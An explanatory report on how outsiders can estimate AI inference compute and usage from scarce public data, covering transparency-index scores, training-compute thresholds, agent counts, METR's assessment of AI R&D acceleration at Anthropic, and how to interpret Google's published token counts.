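# Estimating AI inference compute and usage from scarce public data

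## What inference compute is and how little is published about it

Inference compute is the computing power used to run an AI model after its developer has built it. Every question to a chatbot and every line completed by a coding assistant uses some. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on specialised chips in data centres. The companies that operate these models divide the chips between building new models and serving existing ones. They publish very little about how they divide them, how much text their models process, or who uses the models and how heavily, so outsiders who need such figures have to estimate them.

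### How a model is trained and run

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, the developer feeds the model text, compares its prediction at each point with what came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The final training run is the one that produces a released model. Before that run, developers train smaller trial models, test settings and try designs that they abandon. Research compute is all the computing power used to develop models, including experiments, data generation and runs for models that are never released.

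Models handle text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words (images and sound also become tokens). To answer a question, a model processes the question's tokens, produces one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce the next, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because training also involves calculating how to change each parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those count. A model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, or about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer.

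Four kinds of token matter for estimates. Input tokens are those the model processes as part of a request, including the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the operator's standing instructions. Output tokens are those it generates. Cached tokens are input tokens for which the provider reuses stored calculations, as when a customer asks twenty questions about the same contract. Reasoning tokens are intermediate work that the model generates before its answer, often hidden from the user. These kinds take different amounts of chip time. Chips can process a request's input tokens in parallel but must produce output and reasoning tokens one after another, and cached tokens skip most of the arithmetic. A total that combines all four can therefore represent very different amounts of work.

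Chips come in many types, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, gives the H100 a rating of about 15,800, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing by eight for 8-bit arithmetic gives roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would finish the 500-token answer in a twentieth of a second. Real services run well below it because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and when there are too few customer requests. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a workload achieves. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same answer takes half a second on one H100.

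H100-equivalents measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference. The AI 2027 forecasters call rated speed most directly relevant to training, though still a strong proxy for inference. The research institute Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. An estimate that assumed the number of tokens chips can serve grows in step with H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

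### Two meanings of inference

Inference can mean any run of a model that leaves its parameters unchanged, or it can mean running a model to serve users. Writers on the subject switch between the two meanings, which matters because many parts of research involve inference in the first sense. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, the model writes many attempts at a problem and a grader scores them before the developer adjusts the parameters. Writing the attempts is inference in the first sense, and it can take a large part of the computing power used in this stage of training. Developers also use models to write synthetic data for training other models, and use agents to write code and run experiments.

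Even a project without any of this contains some inference. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the computing that went into the speech model Moshi, separates training from validation and evaluation, in which the developers periodically ran the unfinished model on data outside its training set. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides inference by purpose. Its proposed measure of how a company distributes its compute separates internal inference, such as coding and research agents, from deployment to outside customers.

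From here on, unqualified "inference" means serving users, and running a model for research counts as research compute. The distinction matters because most people who want an inference figure want to know how much demand there is, what it costs to meet, or how much computing power remains for building the next model, and all of these depend on what the chips are used for. The training–inference split is therefore how a developer's computing power, or its cost, is divided between research compute and inference.

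A hypothetical developer has 100 chips. Forty serve users, 25 run models for research (reinforcement-learning attempts, synthetic data and agents), and 35 do other research work. Research accounts for 60 of the chips if they are counted by purpose, but inference accounts for 65 if they are counted by operation, because the 25 chips running models for research then count as inference. Actual splits are close enough to even that the choice of definition can change which category is larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at roughly half research and half inference. The type of evidence can also determine which definition an estimate uses without anyone noticing, since company accounts mostly sort costs by purpose, whereas a measurement of how chips behave would pick up the operation.

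"Training" is similarly ambiguous, since some people use it for the final training run and others for all research compute. The ratio between the two varies too much for a standard multiplier to convert a final run's compute into a developer's research compute. For the Moshi project, the final runs took less than 4 per cent of the computing power, while design and tuning took 71 per cent. IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer gave cost breakdowns to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose. IBM's figures, for a model that cost about $10 million, imply that the final run took about 20 per cent of the money, and Writer's imply about 80 per cent.

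### Who holds the figures, and why they keep them

Developers and cloud companies hold most of the missing numbers. A developer that runs its own service records tokens to bill for them, and it decides which teams get which chips. Chan and colleagues list the distribution of compute as one of the measures that a company could track relatively easily. Cloud companies know how many chips each tenant rents. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Compute use at Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory is harder for an outsider to estimate, because their parent companies own enormous fleets that also serve cloud customers and other AI applications. Even an exact count of the parent's chips would not show the laboratory's share.

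Chip sellers know what they shipped and to whom, but not how buyers use the chips, and they seldom publish even the shipments. Epoch AI's worldwide chip totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). API routers are another source of data. An API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, usually at a price per token, and a router passes requests from many customers to many providers and counts the tokens. *State of AI*, a study by the best-known router, OpenRouter, draws on 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and notes that systematic evidence on real use remains limited. Nagle and Yue (2025), two economists who also worked with OpenRouter's data, estimate that the company handles just under 1 per cent of all language-model inference.

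Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has released, and run it on private machines, where none of these counters records its use. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models about how intensively those businesses use them.

Developers give competition as their main reason for not disclosing information. Anthropic told the index team that it withholds information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property", and gave this reason for 27 of the 100 items. Google gave more detailed reasons. It argued that a FLOP figure for training compute, combined with a parameter count and a summary of the training data, could let rivals reconstruct its approach and could help attackers. It cited confidential business information for total development cost and the lack of a standard method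 for environmental effects. It said that measurement was difficult for some questions about distribution and downstream impact.

Google's argument about reconstruction applies to how a model is built, but it applies poorly to the number of tokens served, which reveals demand and very little about design. A more plausible worry about publishing inference figures is that they would expose costs. Prices per token are public, so a rival or large customer who also knew the volume of each kind of token and the computing power used to serve it could work out the developer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The rival could then undercut the developer's prices, and the customer could bargain for lower ones. Companies therefore release figures when it suits them, and they often give revenue as a run rate, which scales up a recent short period to a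 year.

Companies face little pressure to publish data on inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate models in use, notes that compute thresholds such as the EU AI Act's are based on the computing power used to train a model. An earlier report by Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, says the field has no norms or templates for what to share about models after release, so a company willing to share would have to invent its own format.

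### Why training compute is easier to estimate

Developers also publish little about training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. The survey still charts training compute because Epoch AI, which supplies the data, can estimate it in three ways.

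Training compute can be estimated in three ways. The first is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by 6, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The second is to work from the hardware used. Meta disclosed that training its Llama 4 models took 7.38 million hours of H100 time. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed, that would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but if the chips achieved between 10 and 20 per cent of that speed, the true figure is between about 5 × 10^24 and 1 × 10^25. When neither method is possible, Epoch AI compares a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This third method is the roughest, and closed frontier models are the most likely to need it, but it can still place a model within the right range. Epoch AI has put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

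All three methods work because a training run ends, so its size is fixed, and it leaves traces in the model's scale and ability. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the matching formula (2 × parameters × tokens served) depends on the number of tokens served, which can't be estimated from the model itself. The imaginary model above would use as much compute in service as in its final training run once it had processed 30 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on. A popular assistant might reach that total in weeks, while an unpopular one with the same design and benchmark scores might never reach it.

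### What the Transparency Index measured

Wan and colleagues' index is the most systematic evidence of how little developers publish. Its third and latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens afterwards. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on six more from public material. Two team members independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores. These exchanges raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so the final scores already take the companies' responses into account.

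The average score was 40.69 out of 100. The table shows the percentage of indicators each developer satisfied on compute, on usage data (the amount, type and location of use) and on impact (which products and customers use the model).

| Developer | Compute | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 80 | 86 |
| Writer | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| DeepSeek | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| AI21 Labs | 22 | 20 | 71 |
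| Meta | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| Amazon | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| Google | 11 | 0 | 29 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 60 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 20 | 29 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Average | 26 | 25 | 29 |

Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each scored 11 per cent on compute, which means they met one indicator out of nine. They named their compute provider by saying that they use their own compute. OpenAI scored zero although it filled in its own report. Wan and colleagues found that the models which probably took the most computing power come from the developers that disclose least about it. IBM and Writer show that full disclosure is possible, and the index team takes the wide spread in scores as a sign that opacity is largely a company's choice. That is partly fair, but a company whose model cost $10 million has less to hide from rivals than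 one that spends billions.

The scores overstate how much developers publish that would help estimate inference. All nine compute indicators concern building the model, so a developer could score 100 per cent on compute without publishing any figures on the computing power used to serve its users. A separate indicator covers the compute and time the model needs for one specified task on specified hardware, and only IBM and Writer satisfied it. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic's usage score of 60 per cent owes much to its published analyses of what people use Claude for, including one of a million conversations. The scoring rules also give credit to a developer that explains it lacks the information and names the party that has it, so a developer can score highly on usage without publishing any figures.

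Average scores are hard to compare across editions. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell sharply in 2025, but the team had rewritten the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. Of the new set, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from older ones and nine are unchanged. The set of companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entering for the first time and all scoring below the average. The decline in participation is clearer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, reports that 74 per cent of the companies the project approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025.

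Regardless of the scoring rules, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but a year later it gave no figure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and then stopped disclosing its provider, although the arrangement was well known.

The index describes flagship models as of May 2025, and disclosure has changed a little since. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (April 2026) reviews 13 providers and finds that the leading ones have made significant progress in sharing usage information, while the rest lag behind. It also warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information privately to regulators and partners. Developers still disclose little about hardware, and Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are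 Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* calls for them to document the chips they use for inference as well as training whenever they release a model. Several companies have published the environmental footprint of an average exchange with their chatbots. As Wan and colleagues point out, calculating the total footprint also requires the number of exchanges, which most companies do not publish.

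## Which decisions depend on inference and usage figures

Regulators, grid operators and forecasters all make decisions that depend on how developers use their chips, but they need different figures, and an estimate made for one can be useless to another. A regulator may want to know how many tokens a model uses on one hard problem, while a grid operator wants to know which data centres will draw the power.

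### Rules triggered by training compute

Several laws identify powerful models by their training compute. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's AI safety law sets its threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers chose this measure because more training compute had reliably produced more capable models. That link is weaker for reasoning models, which also gain ability by writing more reasoning tokens before they answer, without using more training compute.

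Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. The model would fall below both thresholds, even though 10^27 is above them. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the same way for a developer to reach frontier ability without triggering the stricter rules.

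*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares this worry with benchmark results. Models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and the gains from extra tokens levelled off for models from every release period. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that matching a model with ten times the training compute takes about 25 times the inference. Token counts from one science benchmark imply a smaller multiple, about 14. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. Models with less training also tend to be smaller and use less compute per token, so the difference in FLOP is probably smaller still.

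Either rate, extended over a 10,000-fold increase, would take Ord's model to roughly 10^27, so the exchange rate supports the example. The levelling-off counts against it, because a model may stop improving long before it has used 10,000 times as many tokens. However, the number of tokens at which scores peaked has grown over time on most of the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla examined. The trade also varies by task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, the larger with nine times the training compute of the smaller. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding test, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test of agents.

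Regulators therefore need to know how much computing power people spend on a single task with a given model, and how much more capable this makes the model. They could not learn this from a developer's total inference. Ord suggests that someone might multiply the usual inference by 100,000 for a few important tasks. If the usual answer takes 10^14 FLOP, each of these tasks takes 10^19 FLOP, or about 14 hours on one H100 at 10 per cent utilisation. A thousand of them would occupy a million H100s for less than a minute, too little to detect in a quarterly total.

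Training compute totals are becoming harder to interpret. Epoch AI points out that training techniques differ in how much ability they produce per unit of compute, with reasoning training as the main example. So two models with the same total could differ considerably in what they can do.

### When chips move from service to training

A developer can also cross a training threshold without buying anything. Suppose it has one million H100-equivalents and moves a fifth of them from serving users to training for 90 days. Each chip has a rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, and utilisation is 30 per cent:

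200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^26 operations

This is about nine times the 10^26 threshold, which the run would cross after ten days. The run would still exceed the threshold at 10 per cent utilisation, with a total of about 3 × 10^26 operations. It would also exceed it if the developer trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which would halve the number of operations at the same utilisation because the H100's rated speed is half as high.

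Chip sales, the size of the developer's data centres and its total computing power would be the same before and after the move. An outsider would need frequent figures for the training–inference split, since an annual average could hide a ten-day run. Even with those figures, the outsider could not be sure that a model had crossed a threshold, because thresholds apply to one model at a time. The same 9 × 10^26 operations spread over a hundred experiments might not take any model past 10^26.

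### The case for rules that reach beyond pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that most existing and proposed rules for advanced AI assume that new abilities come mainly from pretraining. While that was true, regulators could watch a few companies with enormous data centres and roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources used to train it. If new abilities increasingly come from reasoning and other methods, more companies can build frontier models, and in more ways. Caputo wants governments to require more transparency and to monitor other inputs, including data, algorithmic advances and inference compute.

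Caputo and Ord both wrote in 2025, after reports that larger pretraining runs had disappointed their developers. The argument still holds even if pretraining has since recovered, because a rule that counts only training compute misses gains from compute used at answer time.

Caputo takes seriously the burden that extending the rules would place on users and smaller companies. Thresholds based on pretraining put the burden on large companies and leave users alone. Inference happens wherever someone runs a model, including on private machines, and its records describe what people do. A regulator could ask for total tokens by model without learning anything about individuals. But to find the rare customer who uses 100,000 times the usual amount of compute on one problem, someone would have to examine each customer's records, and perhaps read the requests to judge whether the problem was dangerous.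 Smaller companies would also have to keep and submit records that only the largest developers need today.

Ord discusses two less intrusive remedies. Regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained for heavy inference, though this would make the threshold less clear, and clarity is its main virtue. They could also test what models can do when given a large inference budget. Testing looks like the better first step, because the regulator examines the model and not its users. Without evidence about the budgets that real users can afford, however, the testers would have to choose one arbitrarily.

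### How many agents could run at once

Once a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated the number of copies at "millions". Ord treats this number as key to AI governance because it determines how much a new model can affect the world on the day it is ready.

The 200,000 chips in the reallocation example could run 4 million agents if the chips are H100s at 10 per cent utilisation and each agent writes 50 tokens per second. A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so each agent needs 10^13 FLOP per second. One H100 at that utilisation supplies 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, enough for 20 agents. This estimate counts only output. Agents also read long documents and their own earlier work, which would lower the number of agents, while better software can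 raise it by letting each chip serve more tokens.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do. If a new model needs 100 times as many tokens to finish each task, the 4 million agents complete only as many tasks as 40,000 would have before. Ord notes that one can think of this as either fewer copies or slower ones. Using more tokens also raises the cost of each task, so the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Estimating agent numbers therefore requires figures for chips, tokens per second and tokens per task, but developers seldom publish how many tokens agents use on real tasks.

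### Export controls and electricity planning

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips mainly to keep rivals, especially China, from carrying out large training runs. Caputo describes a Biden administration rule from early 2025, since dropped, that would have limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met security requirements. On the assumptions above, 50,000 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 training operations in 90 days or run a million agents. An official setting such a limit needs to know which use matters more and which the buyer is likely to choose.

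H100-equivalents are an especially poor measure of chips suited to inference, because inference often depends more on memory speed than on rated computing speed. A chip with a fifth of the H100's rated computing speed but equally fast memory counts as a fifth of an H100, yet it might serve users almost as well. Officials would need measurements of its tokens per second on current models to judge how much inference it provides.

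Inference affects export controls in two opposing ways. Ord expects these controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI, because many more companies can supply inference than can supply a giant training cluster. He also argues that stolen model weights become less valuable when running the model is the main expense. Chip limits therefore have more force against a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy, since it would need the chips even if it got the model for free. They would do much less to stop a small group that needs high performance on a few tasks.

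Electricity planners need to know where inference takes place. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one data centre, which then needs a very large power supply. Developers can spread inference over many sites, so a shift from training to inference would ease pressure on the most crowded parts of the grid and add demand elsewhere. Planners also need to know the daily pattern of use, because people send more requests at some hours than others.

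Public figures for how AI energy use divides between training and inference are old. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that inference took 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and a 65 per cent share that Meta reported for a language model in 2022. Inference was already the larger part in both cases, but the figures predate the mass use of chatbots and reasoning models, so neither is a sound basis for a forecast now.

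Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also calculate, from a study of the open model BLOOM, that serving 137 million requests would emit as much carbon as training the model did. A service handling a billion such requests a day would reach that number in a little over three hours.

### How fast AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters also need to know how much computing power developers use to run models for their own researchers. This internal use counts as research compute and barely shows up in sales or customer numbers. The most important quantities are the computing power that runs AI agents for research and the computing power left for experiments.

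METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the question from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), quoting the evaluators in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic gave them data on several stages of training, the training compute in each domain, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They also interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

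METR was able to publish its main conclusions and its analysis of a combined benchmark index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though figures near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On the index, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other reasonable ways of fitting the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluators attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

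METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned news report, lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how its compute was divided between capabilities and safety research before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would not have shown the split between training and inference, but it would have given outsiders a rare verified figure on how a developer uses its chips.

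In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling in the pace of overall progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency gains must arrive more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. If compute and efficiency contributed equally before the speedup, efficiency gains must arrive three times as fast.

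Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as research advances.

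By the same formula, a developer that wants to triple its rate of discovery needs nine times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only four and a half times if experiment compute doubles. If a developer doubled its experiment compute by using chips that had been serving customers, outsiders who didn't know this could think it was getting twice as much help from AI as it really was. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so this explanation is less likely in Anthropic's case. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the acceleration can continue, because a shortage of experiment compute could slow it and, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

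Anthropic's safety policy depends on such estimates. The policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

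Anthropic has a weaker case for keeping broad figures secret. Publishing the share of its chips that runs internal agents, rounded to the nearest tenth, would help forecasters without revealing any technique.

### Checking an agreement to limit training

An international agreement to limit training would demand the most from the data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, has proposed one that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22. It would also ban post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining, above 10^23 FLOP.

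The 200,000 chips in the reallocation example would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half hours. A developer taking 90 days would need only about 210 of its million chips, or 0.02 per cent, and no published split would be precise enough to reveal so small a share. Inspectors would have to establish what individual groups of chips were doing, and the developer's total would be little help.

They would also have to distinguish chips used for research from chips serving customers, although the two may look much alike when the research involves running a model for reinforcement learning. Ord describes a process that would make this distinction more important. A developer gives a model extra inference to produce better answers, trains a new model to match those answers without the extra inference, and repeats the cycle. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and within 36 hours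 it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

As of 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory succeed with this method for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it now exist because inference costs have fallen and models have become smaller, but cannot tell from public data whether anyone is using it. Inspectors would need to know where the output went, since the same answers could go to customers or into the next model's training data.

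### Whether total compute is enough

Only some of these decisions need this much detail. For the others, an estimate of total compute is enough. If a developer can move its chips between uses within days, today's split is a poor guide to next month's, and a cautious government should plan for the most that the whole fleet could do. Total compute is also easier to estimate and requires no information about users.

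| Decision | What total compute can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Which small developers could not cross them in a given time | Whether a large developer has crossed them, and what a model gains at answer time |
| Number of agents | The maximum, given tokens per second and per task | How many are running, and for whom |
| Export controls | The most that a buyer could train or serve | Which use the buyer will choose |
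| Electricity | Roughly how much power the chips need in all | Where and when they need it |
| Research speed | The most that experiments and internal agents could use | What they actually use |
| Limits on training | Whether a developer has enough chips to break the limit | Whether it is breaking the limit |

For training thresholds, the objection is strongest when the fleet is small. A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 30 per cent utilisation could perform less than 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so a regulator could rule out a 10^26 run in that time without knowing anything else. For a million H100-equivalents, the same calculation gives almost 5 × 10^27, which only confirms what was already known, that the developer could have crossed the threshold many times over.

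Chips are also less interchangeable than the objection assumes. A cluster built for training can usually serve users, so total compute gives a fair ceiling on the number of agents once the tokens per chip are known. Using serving chips for training is harder, because a fleet spread over many small sites lacks the fast connections that a large training run needs, so total compute can overstate how much a developer could train. A developer that moves chips away from customers also loses revenue, and long contracts may prevent it from moving many. An official planning for the worst case can ignore the lost revenue, but a forecaster estimating the most likely case needs to know how busy the serving chips are.

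## Reading token counts from companies and governments

Token counts are the most direct public evidence of how busy a company's serving chips are. Some companies and the Chinese government publish them, usually as a single number in a speech. Press reports often omit the details needed to interpret that number.

### From a headline to a usable figure

The first step is to find the original statement. Google posts edited transcripts of what its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells developers and investors, so checking a press report takes a few minutes. *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026), a news report on the company's May developer event, makes two mistakes. It says that Google's APIs are "generating" about 19 billion tokens a minute, but the transcript, *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), says "processing", which would include tokens the APIs read. It also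 says that more than 375 cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the past month, but Pichai gave that figure for the past 12 months, so the report overstates those customers' rate of use by a factor of twelve.

The next step is to determine the date and the period. A number announced in July may be for June, and it may be a daily average, a monthly total or a total since launch. Coverage comes next, since the count may include a whole company, only its API, one model or one country.

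Companies rarely publish how their token counts divide between input and output, so an estimator usually has to use a range. If output made up 5 per cent of the 3.2 quadrillion tokens that Google processed each month in spring 2026, its models generated 160 trillion tokens a month; at 30 per cent, they generated 960 trillion. API routers record the split for their own traffic, but that split may differ from Google's.

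The last step is to convert every figure to the same unit. Multiplying a per-minute rate by 1,440 gives the daily total, and multiplying it by 43,200 gives the total for a 30-day month. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. Chinese sources count in 亿 (100 million) and 万亿 (a trillion), so 1000亿 is 100 billion and 140万亿 is 140 trillion. Confusing 亿 with 万亿 changes the result by a factor of 10,000.

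### Google's two series

Google has published a monthly token total for the whole company and a per-minute rate for its APIs. The last column of the table converts the API rate to a 30-day month.

| Date | Company total (trillion a month) | API rate (billion a minute) | API (trillion a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 | – | – |
| May 2025 | 480 | – | – |
| July 2025 | 980 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 7 | 302 |
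| February 2026 | – | 10 | 432 |
| April 2026 | – | 16 | 691 |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 19 | 821 |
| July 2026 | – | 22 | 950 |
| October 2026 | – | nearly 32 | about 1,380 |

Google's reported token total grew unevenly. *Google I/O 2025* (Pichai, 2025) gave a figure of 480 trillion, up fiftyfold from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. The total then doubled in about two months. It rose by only a third between the July announcement and the October earnings call, to 1.3 quadrillion (Pichai, 2025). From then until May 2026, it grew by about 14 per cent a month.

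Google seems to have published no company-wide total since. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave investors only the API rate in July. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports a further API rate but no total from the October results. By then the APIs alone were processing slightly more tokens than the entire company had a year before.

Google has changed its wording for both series. Pichai described the total as covering "our products and APIs" in 2025 and "our surfaces" in 2026, but he compared the old and new numbers directly, so Google apparently regards them as the same measure. The API rate began as customers' "direct API use", a phrase Pichai (2026) still used in April in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. From May he spoke of "our model APIs", which could also include requests from Google's own products and staff. If the count widened too, some of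 the growth since April comes from the new definition. However, Pichai compared July's 22 billion directly with April's 16 billion, which suggests that the count did not widen.

In several of these statements, the API rate covers only Google's own ("first-party") models. Google also rents chips to other AI developers, and Anthropic has announced plans to use up to a million of them. The API rate excludes tokens that Claude processes on Google's hardware, and the total presumably does too, so neither series measures all the inference in Google's data centres.

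### How much of the total comes through the API

In May 2026 Pichai gave both figures in the same speech, which makes it possible to compare them:

19 billion × 43,200 minutes ≈ 821 trillion tokens a month

821 trillion ÷ 3,200 trillion ≈ 26 per cent

If Google defines the two counts the same way, about a quarter of its tokens therefore went through its APIs. The October 2025 figures give 23 per cent. The rest went to Google's own products, such as Search, the Gemini app and Workspace, and perhaps to its own staff.

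The API share of the total depends on whether each figure includes cached tokens. Suppose that half of all API tokens are cached. If only the API rate includes cached tokens, the comparable API volume is 410 trillion, or 13 per cent of the total. If only the company total includes them, the comparable volume is 1,642 trillion, or 51 per cent. Google probably draws both numbers from the same records, so these are extremes. A more likely problem is that the rate per minute comes from a busy hour. If average traffic were two thirds of the stated rate, the share would fall to 17 per cent.

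The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the missing total. Tokens outside the API came to about 2.4 quadrillion a month in May 2026. If that figure had not grown by October, adding 1.4 quadrillion from the API would give 3.8 quadrillion. If the API share had stayed between 23 and 26 per cent, the total would be between 5.3 and 5.9 quadrillion. The higher estimate is more plausible, because non-API tokens had more than doubled between October 2025 and May 2026, but a careful report would include both.

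Pichai said in May that Google's internal AI developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. That is about 90 trillion a month, or 3 per cent of Google's total if that total includes internal use. Some of this work goes into improving Gemini, and that part belongs with research compute.

### Counts from OpenAI, Microsoft and ByteDance

Other companies' figures cover different products. OpenAI said at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 260 trillion a month. Google's API was processing about 300 trillion a month at the time, so the two API businesses were similar in size by this measure. But OpenAI's figure excludes ChatGPT, the company's most widely used product, so it can't be used to estimate the company's total.

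Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in April 2025 that the company had processed over 100 trillion tokens in the previous quarter, including 50 trillion in March. Dividing the quarterly total by three gives about 33 trillion a month, a third less than the March figure.

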